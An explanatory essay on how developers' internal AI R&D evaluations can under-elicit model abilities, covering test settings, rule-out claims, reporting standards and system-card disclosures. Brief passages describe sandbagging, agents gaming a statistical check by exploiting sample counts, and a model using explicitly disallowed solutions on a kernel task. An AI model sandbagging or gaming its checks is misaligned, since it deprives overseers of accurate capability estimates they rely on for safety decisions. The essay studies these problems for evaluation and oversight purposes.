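# Detecting Under-Elicitation in Developers' Internal AI R&amp;D Evaluations

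## How a research-task evaluation works and how it can come out too low

An AI R&D evaluation tests how well an AI model does AI research or engineering, such as speeding up the training of another model. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests on their own models and describe the results in a system card, the report they publish with a new model on its abilities, tests and risks. The companies use the results, along with other evidence, to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use internally.

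The score depends on the tester as well as the model. Most models do better with good tools, plenty of time and several tries. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for getting a model to show its full ability. Under-elicitation means testing a model so weakly that it scores below what it could reach with effort that is realistic for the risk in question. Someone who reads only the system card may be unable to tell when this has happened. Developers could publish their test settings, outsiders could run the same model again, or evaluators could work inside the company. Some people, however, think a developer's wider evidence about its model is already enough.

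### One task from start to finish

A research-task evaluation tests an agent, which is a model inside a program (the scaffold, or harness) that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In the general form described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the agent writes and runs code to produce an artifact, such as model weights or faster code, and a task-specific function scores the artifact.

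One popular task is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that the work resembles real pretraining research. Some contestants' ideas have been used in large models. For example, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. The contest's long record of improvements by humans also gives a rough sense of how much human effort each gain took.

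Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. In each run, the agent started with a machine with eight H200 GPUs (Nvidia's data-center processors), a code repository, a rulebook and one short message. Its instructions in that message were to follow the rulebook, never stop or ask for help, and reach the target loss, a measure of prediction error, in as few steps as possible. The agent worked alone and without internet access, editing the training script, running it, reading the loss and choosing what to try next. The longest run lasted more than eight days.

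To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. A checking script accepted the claim only if the average loss beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, closing about 82% of that gap (564 of 690 steps).

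Other tasks use a threshold instead of a human record. One of Anthropic's tasks measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. Anthropic counts a speedup of more than 4× as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, and Claude Mythos 5 averaged about 70×.

### Settings that can hold a score down

Almost everything in Prime Intellect's set-up was a choice, and other choices could have produced a lower number from the same model. These are the main ones:

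- Model version. Companies save many snapshots of a model during training and keep variants with different safeguards. An early snapshot may lack abilities that the final model has.
- Reasoning effort. Many models have a setting for how much they think before they act. Prime Intellect nearly always chose the maximum, although in a few trial runs the top three levels gave similar results.
- Scaffold. This determines which tools the model has, what it can look back on, and what happens when it stalls. Prime Intellect's launcher repeated the goal to any model that got stuck. Without that feature, some runs might have ended there.
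- Token budget. This is the most text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that an agent may read and write on one attempt.
- Experiment compute. These are the processors and hours that the agent may use for its own experiments, as distinct from the compute that runs the model. Prime Intellect contrasts its eight H200s with OpenAI's speedrun test, which used a single H100 for less than a day.
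- Wall-clock limit. Fable 5's best run stood at 3,010 steps after 24 hours. Had the test ended there, it would have closed about 41% of the gap, half of what it eventually closed.
- Number of attempts. An attempt is one independent run from the start. Long research tasks are noisy, and two of Prime Intellect's runs with the same model and scaffold typically stood about 54 steps apart after a day.
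- How the tester combines the attempts. The tester can report the average, the best of k attempts (best-of-k), or the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k). In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 31 on one research task, while the best of its three attempts scored about 80.

A developer can report most of this in a few lines. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model must predict which altered virus shells can still package DNA. The card lists a 24-hour limit, one H100, two million tokens, no internet access and eight attempts, all by the final version of the model.

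The settings also interact. A large token budget is of little use to an agent that runs out of time first, and extra GPUs don't help an agent that stops after one experiment. So it is hard to say in general how much a weak set-up lowers a score. As a rough indication, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

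### Why a low score needs more support than a high one

Let T be the score that would cause concern, s the score the tester measured, and c the score the model would reach with realistic effort. Leaving aside noise and cheating, s is no higher than c if the tester used no more than realistic effort. In that case, if s is at or above T, c is too, and the model has the ability even if the test was clumsy. If s is below T, c may or may not reach T. Under-elicitation is the gap between c and s, and the tester can't tell how large it is from s alone.

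This matters because developers have made rule-out claims, concluding from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic long reported a suite of research tasks for this purpose. It reasoned that a model that failed them lacked the skills it would probably need to speed up AI research in a meaningful way. This reasoning also assumes that a model with those skills would have passed, and only strong elicitation can justify that assumption. Broader conclusions about risk can depend on this inference. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traces how Anthropic based its conclusion that the overall risk from automated R&D was very low on its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers.

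High scores can also mislead. In earlier experiments by Prime Intellect, some agents got past the statistical check by exploiting the number of samples, so the later rulebook fixed that number at eight. A good speedrun result may also be weak evidence of ability in other research. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a budget version of the speedrun and thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. It also suspected that much real AI research depends on judgment when feedback is sparser and more expensive.

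A test can also become too easy. Claude Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks in Anthropic's suite, and the company no longer treats the suite as evidence that a model falls short of its risk thresholds. METR had the same problem when it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Better elicitation would not help here. Under-elicitation is a concern for tests that are still hard enough for a model to fail.

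### Why developers make rule-out claims, and why their tests may be weak

The large developers have published safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous abilities to precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stricter security controls in place. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. The sign would be either a superhuman research agent or several months in which models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that point OpenAI commits to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers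 at competitive cost, or if AI research automation is dramatically speeding up progress.

A score under the line can therefore save a company from spending a lot of money and time. This incentive can affect results even if nobody cheats, because a team that gets an alarming score has good reason to check it again, while a team that gets a comfortably low one has little reason to spend another week on better prompts.

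Good elicitation also takes a lot of work. METR's *Resources*, a set of early guidelines for testing autonomous abilities, aims for the level of elicitation that a small, experienced team could reach within a month, and METR describes even that as a compromise between safety and cost. The team has to go through the model's failures and decide which ones a little more work would fix. The final estimate will be too low if the team mistakes a fixable failure for a real limit, and too high if it dismisses a real limit as fixable.

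Hardware also limits how much testing is possible. Even Prime Intellect, which set out to test at unusual scale, could not afford several multi-day runs for each model. In most cases it launched at least three, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. METR capped its speedrun tests at five days and $10,000 per agent. The time between releases has also been shrinking, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it needed evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks to validate the quick ones. That is sensible as long as the deeper checks happen before anyone relies on a low score.

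AI companies also have a reason to avoid under-elicitation, because they want their models to be good at research. Their engineers spend their days learning how to get useful work out of the models, but that knowledge may not reach the people who run the safety tests.

### Strong enough compared with what

No test draws out everything a model can do, so evaluators need a standard for how strong elicitation should be. AISI relates elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of the people who might misuse a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model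 itself might do in deployment, where real inputs could bring out dangerous behavior that never appeared in the test.

When the concern is what people might do with a model, Redwood compares the testers' labor and skill with the users'. The testers stand in for the users, so they need to be the more capable group. In Redwood's terrorism example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail to do something with the model, that is fair evidence that the terrorists couldn't do it either.

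For AI R&D the comparison is reversed. The users who matter most are the developer's own researchers, who know the model better than almost anyone, have the company's best internal tools, and can use far more compute on a promising project than an evaluation team gets for a test. If a few evaluators give an agent one GPU for a day and it fails, that is weak evidence of what the research staff could do with it. A rule-out claim about AI R&D ought to rest on a test near the staff's own level, with the company's best scaffold and as much compute as the company would realistically give to such work. Outsiders can rarely match that, which is a large part of why under-elicitation is hard for them to detect.

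A low score can also become outdated. Redwood limits its analysis to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and it suggests repeating the evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. If a company builds a much better research scaffold in June, it can no longer rely on a low score from March, even if the model is the same.

### Refusals, broken environments and sandbagging

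A low score can have causes other than weak elicitation, and allowing more tokens or attempts will not necessarily fix them.

One reason a score can come out too low is refusal, where safety training leads the model to decline a task or do it halfheartedly. This is mostly a problem in fields like biology. Anthropic found that several of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1 were prone to refusals, and took some of the scores from an earlier helpful-only model, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse. Even that model occasionally refused or underperformed. Refusals are probably a smaller worry in AI R&D tests, because a task like speeding up a training script looks harmless by comparison.

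A broken test environment can also make the result too low. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its small-model training task had been running on whatever type of processor each virtual machine was assigned, so the measured speedups varied with the hardware. A better scaffold would not have fixed this. When the company repeated the test on one fixed processor type, the average speedup rose from about 35× to 51× for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 42× to 61× for Claude Mythos Preview, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.5.

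A model sandbags when it deliberately scores below its ability. It can waste a budget of any size, and Redwood's generalization-bounding elicitation is meant for this case. Fine-tuning on the task may remove the behavior, though Redwood Research treats that as an open empirical question. Redwood expects a model to have trouble hiding its research ability in general, because so many engineers are trying to make it better at research. Training is less likely to remove sandbagging on a few important tests, although the low scores may look odd beside the model's other results.

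The cause of a low result is not always obvious from the score. On the repaired training task, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 33×, far below the 51× of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimization and judged the result good enough, though its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's strongest. Anthropic mentions no refusal or fault in the environment, and does not suggest that the model held back on purpose. A researcher who wanted a faster script would have told the model to keep going, so 33× is an under-elicited score by the standard of what Anthropic's own staff could get from it.

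## The view that developers should publish their test settings

One proposed remedy for under-elicitation is for developers to state how they ran each evaluation. A reader who knows the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts can at least judge whether the test was serious. Supporters have written several reporting standards, mostly for other kinds of tests, and have checked how well developers' reports meet them.

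### The complaint about Anthropic's research tests

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that analyzes AI companies' safety claims, argued in June 2025 that the evaluation results published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly don't support the companies' conclusion that their models are not too dangerous. The companies rarely explained what score would have changed their minds. He also thought they were under-eliciting their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how badly. He admitted that the lack of information made a systematic analysis impossible and that he had cherry-picked his examples.

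His main example was RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. Anthropic ran some of these tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.24, and on its predecessor, which scored 0.21. METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result for the same model, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

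Anthropic wrote that differences in infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable with METR's, and that it aimed to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have mentioned METR's result and worked out how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation and how much from calculating the score differently. He had not investigated this himself, and he noted that METR's reporting method seemed complicated. Readers could not tell how much each factor contributed, so the gap does not prove that Anthropic under-elicited the model by 0.30. Full settings from both testers would have helped readers begin to separate the two factors.

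He also pointed out that Anthropic had run one task only four times, although its scores varied a lot between trials. This is a slightly different problem, because an average over a few trials can come out too high as easily as too low. With four independent trials, the standard error of the average is still half the standard deviation of a single trial. Running few trials lowers the result only if the tester reports the best score.

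Stein-Perlman also objected to how Anthropic counted successes. The company had once planned to use pass@10, which counts a task as passed if any of ten tries succeeds. It reasoned that a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. It later used pass@1, which allows a single try. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10% under pass@1 and about 65% under pass@10. Stein-Perlman made this objection about SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes problems in real software projects, and he mentioned that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him. He also applied it to Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI R&D tasks, where it is stronger because a researcher can run ten copies of the agent, score the results with a program, and keep the best script. A single attempt is closer to real use when somebody has to read all ten answers to find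 the good one.

The choice of test settings can change the result a great deal. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI R&D evaluation, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

### The replies, and what Anthropic changed

Some commenters on Stein-Perlman's post agreed with him. One said that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that companies' hacking tests must therefore be under-elicited. Another asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is.

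The best defense of the companies came from a commenter who thought very demanding standards of evidence were probably necessary. The tests of the time did not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could do well on them and still be of limited use at work. If the tests already overstated a model's practical ability, under-elicitation mattered much less. Even this commenter thought Anthropic should explain its reasoning better. The defense has since weakened, because it relied on agents being poor at long projects, and by August 2026 Prime Intellect had agents working on a single research task for days.

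Stein-Perlman himself doubted that evaluation results had much effect on what companies did. He thought that reporting and explaining the results should be easy, while better elicitation and real accountability would take more work.

Anthropic's later reports fixed some of these problems. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the main settings for at least one test, in biology. Anthropic also explained the hardware fault in its small-model training task and published the scores from before and after the repair. There was no such explanation for RE-Bench. Anthropic compared its models' best attempts on the training task as well as their averages, which gives readers more information than a pass@1 score. These changes don't explain the old gap with METR, but the gap matters less in practice now that Anthropic no longer relies on its research suite to rule out dangerous abilities.

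### What STREAM requires

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). They wrote it for question sets and similar tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each worth half a point at the minimum level and one point at the full-credit level. Developers get credit only for information in the model report itself (also called a system card).

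These are the criteria that bear most directly on under-elicitation:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any was identical to the released model | If none was, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
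| Elicitation methods | The prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | The same in much more detail, with the limits on tokens or time and the way the testers developed their prompts |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs as well |
| Other test conditions | Results under different safeguards, tools or similar, or a statement that the developer tried none | Summary statistics for each condition, or a reason for trying none |

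McCaslin and colleagues use a hypothetical model to illustrate the criterion on other test conditions. The model averages 47.3% under the standard set-up, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with the better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five samples. If the developer's threshold were 60%, only the last result would cause concern, and a report that gave only the first would look reassuring.

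Another criterion covers the rule-out claim. For full credit, the developer must say which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before or after running the test. Stein-Perlman wanted something similar when he complained that companies didn't say what would change their minds.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a hopeless test, although a competent reader of that description would know not to trust the result.

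McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending the standard to AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. For AI R&D evaluations, however, the minimum should at least require developers to state any limits on tokens or time, which the current version does not. Leaving them out is reasonable for a test made of short questions, but on a research task the limit can matter as much as the scaffold, as Claude Fable 5's days-long speedrun showed.

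### How three reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM, which they co-wrote, to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two of the three scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

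None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation for any chemical or biological test, and none gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. The reports did better on other criteria. At least one of them met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison at least partly, and eight fully. The numbers were lower for individual tests. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

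One of their examples shows how much results can depend on a single setting. OpenAI gave its models a multiple-choice version of a virology test in which one answer was correct, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires picking all the correct answers. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. This was hardly misconduct, since OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterward, but few readers would have guessed how much the format mattered.

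The comparison is limited as evidence about AI R&D because it covers only chemical and biological tests, in three reports that predate the standard. Reed and colleagues accept that others might score some items differently, and they had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed over time.

### Other checklists and cards

AISI's checklist deals more with running a good elicitation experiment than with publishing one. The testers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, check for egregious failures and fix them, give the model suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. AISI's researchers also report which techniques failed, so that their colleagues don't waste time on them again. Outside readers could use this record to see how hard the testers tried.

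The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) extends this to evaluators outside government. The network's members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. The guidance recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also adopts AISI's way of dividing a test: two to five items for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Without this division, testers may tune their methods to the same questions they score, and the result will be too high. Dividing a test is hard with research tasks because a suite may contain only a handful, and with six tasks the final score might depend on one.

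The network also advises evaluators to compare their scores with those that developers and others have published, and to investigate any large discrepancy. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to do the same with METR's result. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, though the network notes that many of the practices apply to them. NIST, the US standards agency, included agents in a draft that it opened for comment in January 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but following the draft is voluntary. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results that hold under real conditions) and reproducibility, so a test much weaker than real use should not satisfy it.

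*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the testers' circumstances. An audit card states who the evaluators were, how much access they had to the model, and how much computing power, time and money they could use. The paper examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, and only seven specified these resources. An audit card should also say what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training or a change in the surrounding system, but none of the 20 reports did. This omission is serious for AI R&D evaluations because a better scaffold can quickly make a low score outdated.

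The cards proposed in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) are much shorter. They are meant to be quick for developers to fill in and hard for readers to miss, so they list little more than each ability, the benchmark, the metric and the score. The score comes from plain prompting without worked examples, and developers may add results from other prompting methods. This format is convenient for comparing chatbots but of little use for detecting under-elicitation in a research agent, because the card has no place for the scaffold, the token budget or the hours, and the common condition is a simple prompt whose results may be far from the model's best.

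*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a similar name but works differently. It collects published results automatically and flags missing information. The database covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. The fields that the researchers consider necessary for rerunning an agent test include the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits, and the last two were missing from every agent result in the database. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. In these cases, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

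Those figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and contributions from the public, so it may miss a setting that a company mentions only in the text of a long system card. It also contains little information on companies' private research tasks. It is still the broadest evidence available, and it suggests that complete reporting was rare in 2026.

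### What a report on a research task should include

Adapted to AI R&D, these standards point to the following fields, in addition to the model version and any active safeguards:

- Scaffold and version. A model may do much better in a newer scaffold. The report should also say how the scaffold compares with the one the company's own researchers use, which is the standard that a rule-out claim about AI R&D has to meet.
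- Tools. An agent may fail because it lacks internet access or a way to measure where its code is slow. The company's staff would simply give it the tool.
- Reasoning effort. More effort generally produces better results at a higher cost. A developer that tested at a middle setting to save money should say so.
- Token budget and tokens used. The budget shows what the agent could have spent, and the usage shows whether it came close. If most agents stopped after a tenth of their tokens, a larger budget would probably not have helped.
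- Hardware and hours. These determine how many experiments the agent can run. The exact type of processor matters too, as Anthropic's training task showed.
- Attempts and how the tester combined them. Google DeepMind's recalculated score shows how much this matters. The best solution is to publish the score of every attempt, since readers can then work out both the average and the maximum.
- Share of runs stopped by a limit. If most of the runs ended because time or tokens ran out, the score partly reflects the limit. STREAM has no criterion for this, probably because it hardly arises with short questions.
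- Elicitation methods tried and dropped. A low score is more convincing if the team tried several scaffolds and prompts and found that the score stopped rising. The report should include the failures and say roughly how much staff time the work took.

Most of this would fit in a short table. The last item takes more work, because someone has to keep notes during the experiments.

### Trade secrets, box-ticking and trust

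Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. The main worry in biology is that a description of strong elicitation would help attackers, whereas in AI R&D it is more likely to help competitors, because a company's best research scaffold may be part of its commercial advantage. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for it in the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), has a similar arrangement, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer.

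That seems a reasonable way to handle scaffolds and prompts, since trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a scaffold's code. The other fields hardly need it. A rival might learn something about running costs from the token counts, but it could not build a better agent from the length of the test, the number of attempts or the share of runs that hit a time limit.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering. ISED also cautions that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting adds work for evaluators who are already short of resources. Reuel and colleagues note that this kind of documentation has not been widely adopted, which is one reason they extract the information automatically.

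STREAM tries to deal with this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. It also includes sample answers, which take only a few sentences for many of the criteria. The burden should be even smaller for research tasks, because the testing software can log most of the numbers. Numbers, such as the share of runs that ran out of time, are also harder to pad than descriptions. A developer can write a paragraph about its "extensive elicitation" without telling the reader anything.

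But disclosure doesn't make a company improve its test. Stein-Perlman gives the example of Meta, which concluded from low scores on its own hacking benchmark that language models were not yet much of a threat. Other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one of the tests rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of the benchmark, Meta listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method. Readers knew to discount the result, but they still had to rely on someone else to find out what the models could do.

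The most serious objection is that readers can't check whether the developer used the settings it lists. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Testers can partly address this by registering their plans in advance, as *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, requires. A developer that has committed to ten attempts and a 48-hour limit can't quietly shorten the test after seeing a worrying score. But an outsider still needs the logs to confirm that the tests followed the plan. An independent party's assessment is more credible if it has seen those logs and not just the company's description of them.

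Staufer and colleagues reply that fraud is not unique to AI, and that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. Published settings would make both easier, because an employee or a regulator could check a stated token budget against the records.

However, most of the critics' complaints are about weak tests and poor explanations, and publication helps more with those than with fraud. Stein-Perlman could object to Anthropic's use of four trials and pass@1 only because the company had disclosed those settings. He did not accuse it of inventing them.

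## What developers publish and why they consider it enough

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their AI R&D tests in their system cards but leave out settings that a reader would need to judge how strong the tests were. Their main defense is that the scores are only part of their evidence. Anthropic also surveys its staff about what a model can do and studies how they use it, and OpenAI has cited an outside assessment by METR. If that other evidence is good, a weak scaffold on one task may not matter much.

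### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers two suites of research tests. The first has six tasks, most of which involve improving machine-learning code. The second consists of training exercises and scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers five tests, which OpenAI introduced earlier that year with GPT-5.6. In the table, "not stated" means the company's written description of the test omits the detail. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip.

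| Test | Hardware | Time limit | Score used | Threshold or reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: faster kernels | Not stated | Not stated | Best of 30 trials | 100× speedup |
| Anthropic: forecasting | Virtual machine with a GPU | Not stated | Best of 30 trials | A human expert's error |
| Anthropic: scaffold for a weaker model | Not stated | Not stated | Best of 30 trials | 0.9 |
| Anthropic: training a small language model | Ordinary processor | Not stated | Average | 4× speedup |
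| Anthropic: training a four-legged walker | Not stated | "Limited training budget" | Best of 30 trials | 12 |
| Anthropic: writing a compiler | Not stated | Not stated | Share of test cases passed | 90% |
| Anthropic: research projects (second suite) | Not stated | Not stated | Weighted average of the tasks | 0.6 |
| OpenAI: debugging research experiments | Not stated | Not stated | Share of 41 bugs | Exists, but value not stated |
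| OpenAI: kernels for its own chips | OpenAI's own hardware | Not stated | Speed against a baseline | Not stated |
| OpenAI: nanoGPT | One H100 | Not stated | Share of training time saved | Best human solution, 72.38% |
| OpenAI: post-training a small model | One H100 | 5 hours | Share of the gap to a finished model | 1, matching the finished model |
| OpenAI: machine-learning competitions | GPUs, number not stated | Not stated | Percentile among stronger solutions | Not stated |

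The table has no column for token budgets because neither company reports a budget for any of these tests. Neither company describes its scaffold in enough detail for a reader to picture it, either. Anthropic writes that the model had various tools, and that the team revised its prompts after studying failures, tried different prompt lengths, and added self-reflection and external memory. OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant. These steps are sensible, but a reader can't tell how long they took.

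Anthropic is much more open about the number of attempts. It ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result, which largely addresses Stein-Perlman's complaints about four trials and single attempts. On the medium variant of the forecasting task, Opus 4.6 beat the human expert in only one of the 30 trials, and running just four of them would have missed that result about 87% of the time. Anthropic also tested several snapshots of the model, including helpful-only versions, and considered the highest scores any of them reached. OpenAI's written descriptions of its five tests don't give the number of attempts, although agents in the machine-learning competitions may submit up to three solutions and see each one's score.

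Prime Intellect's descriptions of two of these tests match the cards on hardware. Anthropic's small-model training task runs on a CPU, and OpenAI's nanoGPT test runs on one H100. But neither of OpenAI's cards gives a time limit for nanoGPT, so readers can't use them to check that the test lasts less than a day.

The nanoGPT score is the share of the baseline training time that the agent saves. An agent that makes no improvement scores 0. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. OpenAI's description of the test links to a contest entry from November 2024. If that entry is the best human solution OpenAI refers to, people have since had more than a year and a half to beat it.

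### Better disclosure in the same documents

Both companies describe their settings more fully for other tests. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of command-line work, Anthropic specifies the scaffold, the type of cloud machine, the memory and processor limits, and the timeout policy. It reports running each of 89 tasks 15 times, and it published the code that connects the test to the scaffold.

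OpenAI does something similar for its hacking tests. In one, experts gave GPT-6 Astra the standard harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, along with web access and up to 64 subagents, and asked it to break into a widely used browser. The model produced its first working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. For another test, OpenAI reports the success rate at different numbers of tokens. This is a capability curve, a plot of a model's score against its budget, and it shows whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

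The companies evidently know how to report such settings and have room for them. The difference in effort may matter even more than the difference in reporting. OpenAI let Astra work on a browser for more than a day, but it stops its post-training test after five hours. The original version of that test allowed ten hours, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it reduced the limit.

More reasoning effort does not always improve scores, however. When OpenAI ran the post-training test on GPT-5.6, it found that models at higher reasoning efforts sometimes optimized too narrowly against the evaluation and did worse. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort on MCP-Atlas, one of the company's general capability tests. A developer that turns every setting up may therefore miss the model's best score.

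### A kernel task on which a new scaffold doubled the score

One of Anthropic's own results shows how much a standard setup can understate a model's ability. In the kernel task, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427×, about 2.25 times as much, with an experimental one.

The difference between the two scaffolds looks larger when measured in human work. Anthropic estimates that a 200× speedup equals about eight hours of expert work and a 300× speedup about forty. By that measure, the model's result was equivalent to just under eight hours of work with the standard scaffold and more than forty with the experimental one. Anthropic concluded that there was "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations."

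Here the developer itself is describing under-elicitation. The experimental scaffold was Anthropic's, so its researchers could presumably have used it in their work, and any estimate of what the model could do with realistic effort should take it into account.

Some of the 2.25× difference may have another cause. The 190× and the 427× are both best results, and Anthropic doesn't describe the experimental scaffold or say how many attempts the model had with it. Anthropic also found that, in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly disallowed. It doesn't say whether such solutions contributed to either result. If they contributed only to the 427×, cheating accounts for part of the difference.

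The formal result was the same either way, because the model's mean score was already above the 100× threshold. The second scaffold changed Anthropic's idea of how close the model was to doing a researcher's job. In the summary of its findings, the company cites the 427× figure to support the view that models with very good scaffolding may be near its threshold for AI R&D.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that weakened its own case. But it doesn't report the experimental scaffold's results on the other tasks, so it is hard to know whether the kernel task was unusual. Readers also can't tell from the card how much better the scaffold could still get.

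OpenAI also has a stronger harness than the one it tests with, at least for machine-learning competitions. It uses this harness, which spends extra computing power, to produce a set of good solutions, then runs models without it and reports where their solutions rank in the set. This is a reasonable way to build a scale that is hard to max out. But the score measures the model without the stronger harness, and a researcher who wanted to win the competition would use that harness. OpenAI could make the result much more useful for a rule-out claim by also reporting how Astra does with the stronger harness.

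### The case for a fixed setup

Developers have a good reason to keep using the same scaffold, because it lets them compare models. When only the model changes, a higher score probably means a better model. Anthropic's chart of kernel results shows several models with the standard scaffold. Anthropic may have left out the 427× result to keep the models comparable, and leaving it out did have that effect.

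A developer can also base part of a safety argument on a comparison between models. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already assessed as very low. Opus 5 also showed no new concerning alignment properties. For this kind of argument, testing both models in the same way matters more than getting the highest possible score from either.

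A common setup may still suit one model better than another. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with the same harness. When Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's own harness, it scored 64.7%, which cut Opus 4.6's lead from 7.9 points to 0.7. Opus 4.6 might also have done better in a harness built for it. For a similar reason, Claude Opus 4.8 came out far behind its predecessor on the small-model training task, where it tended to stop early.

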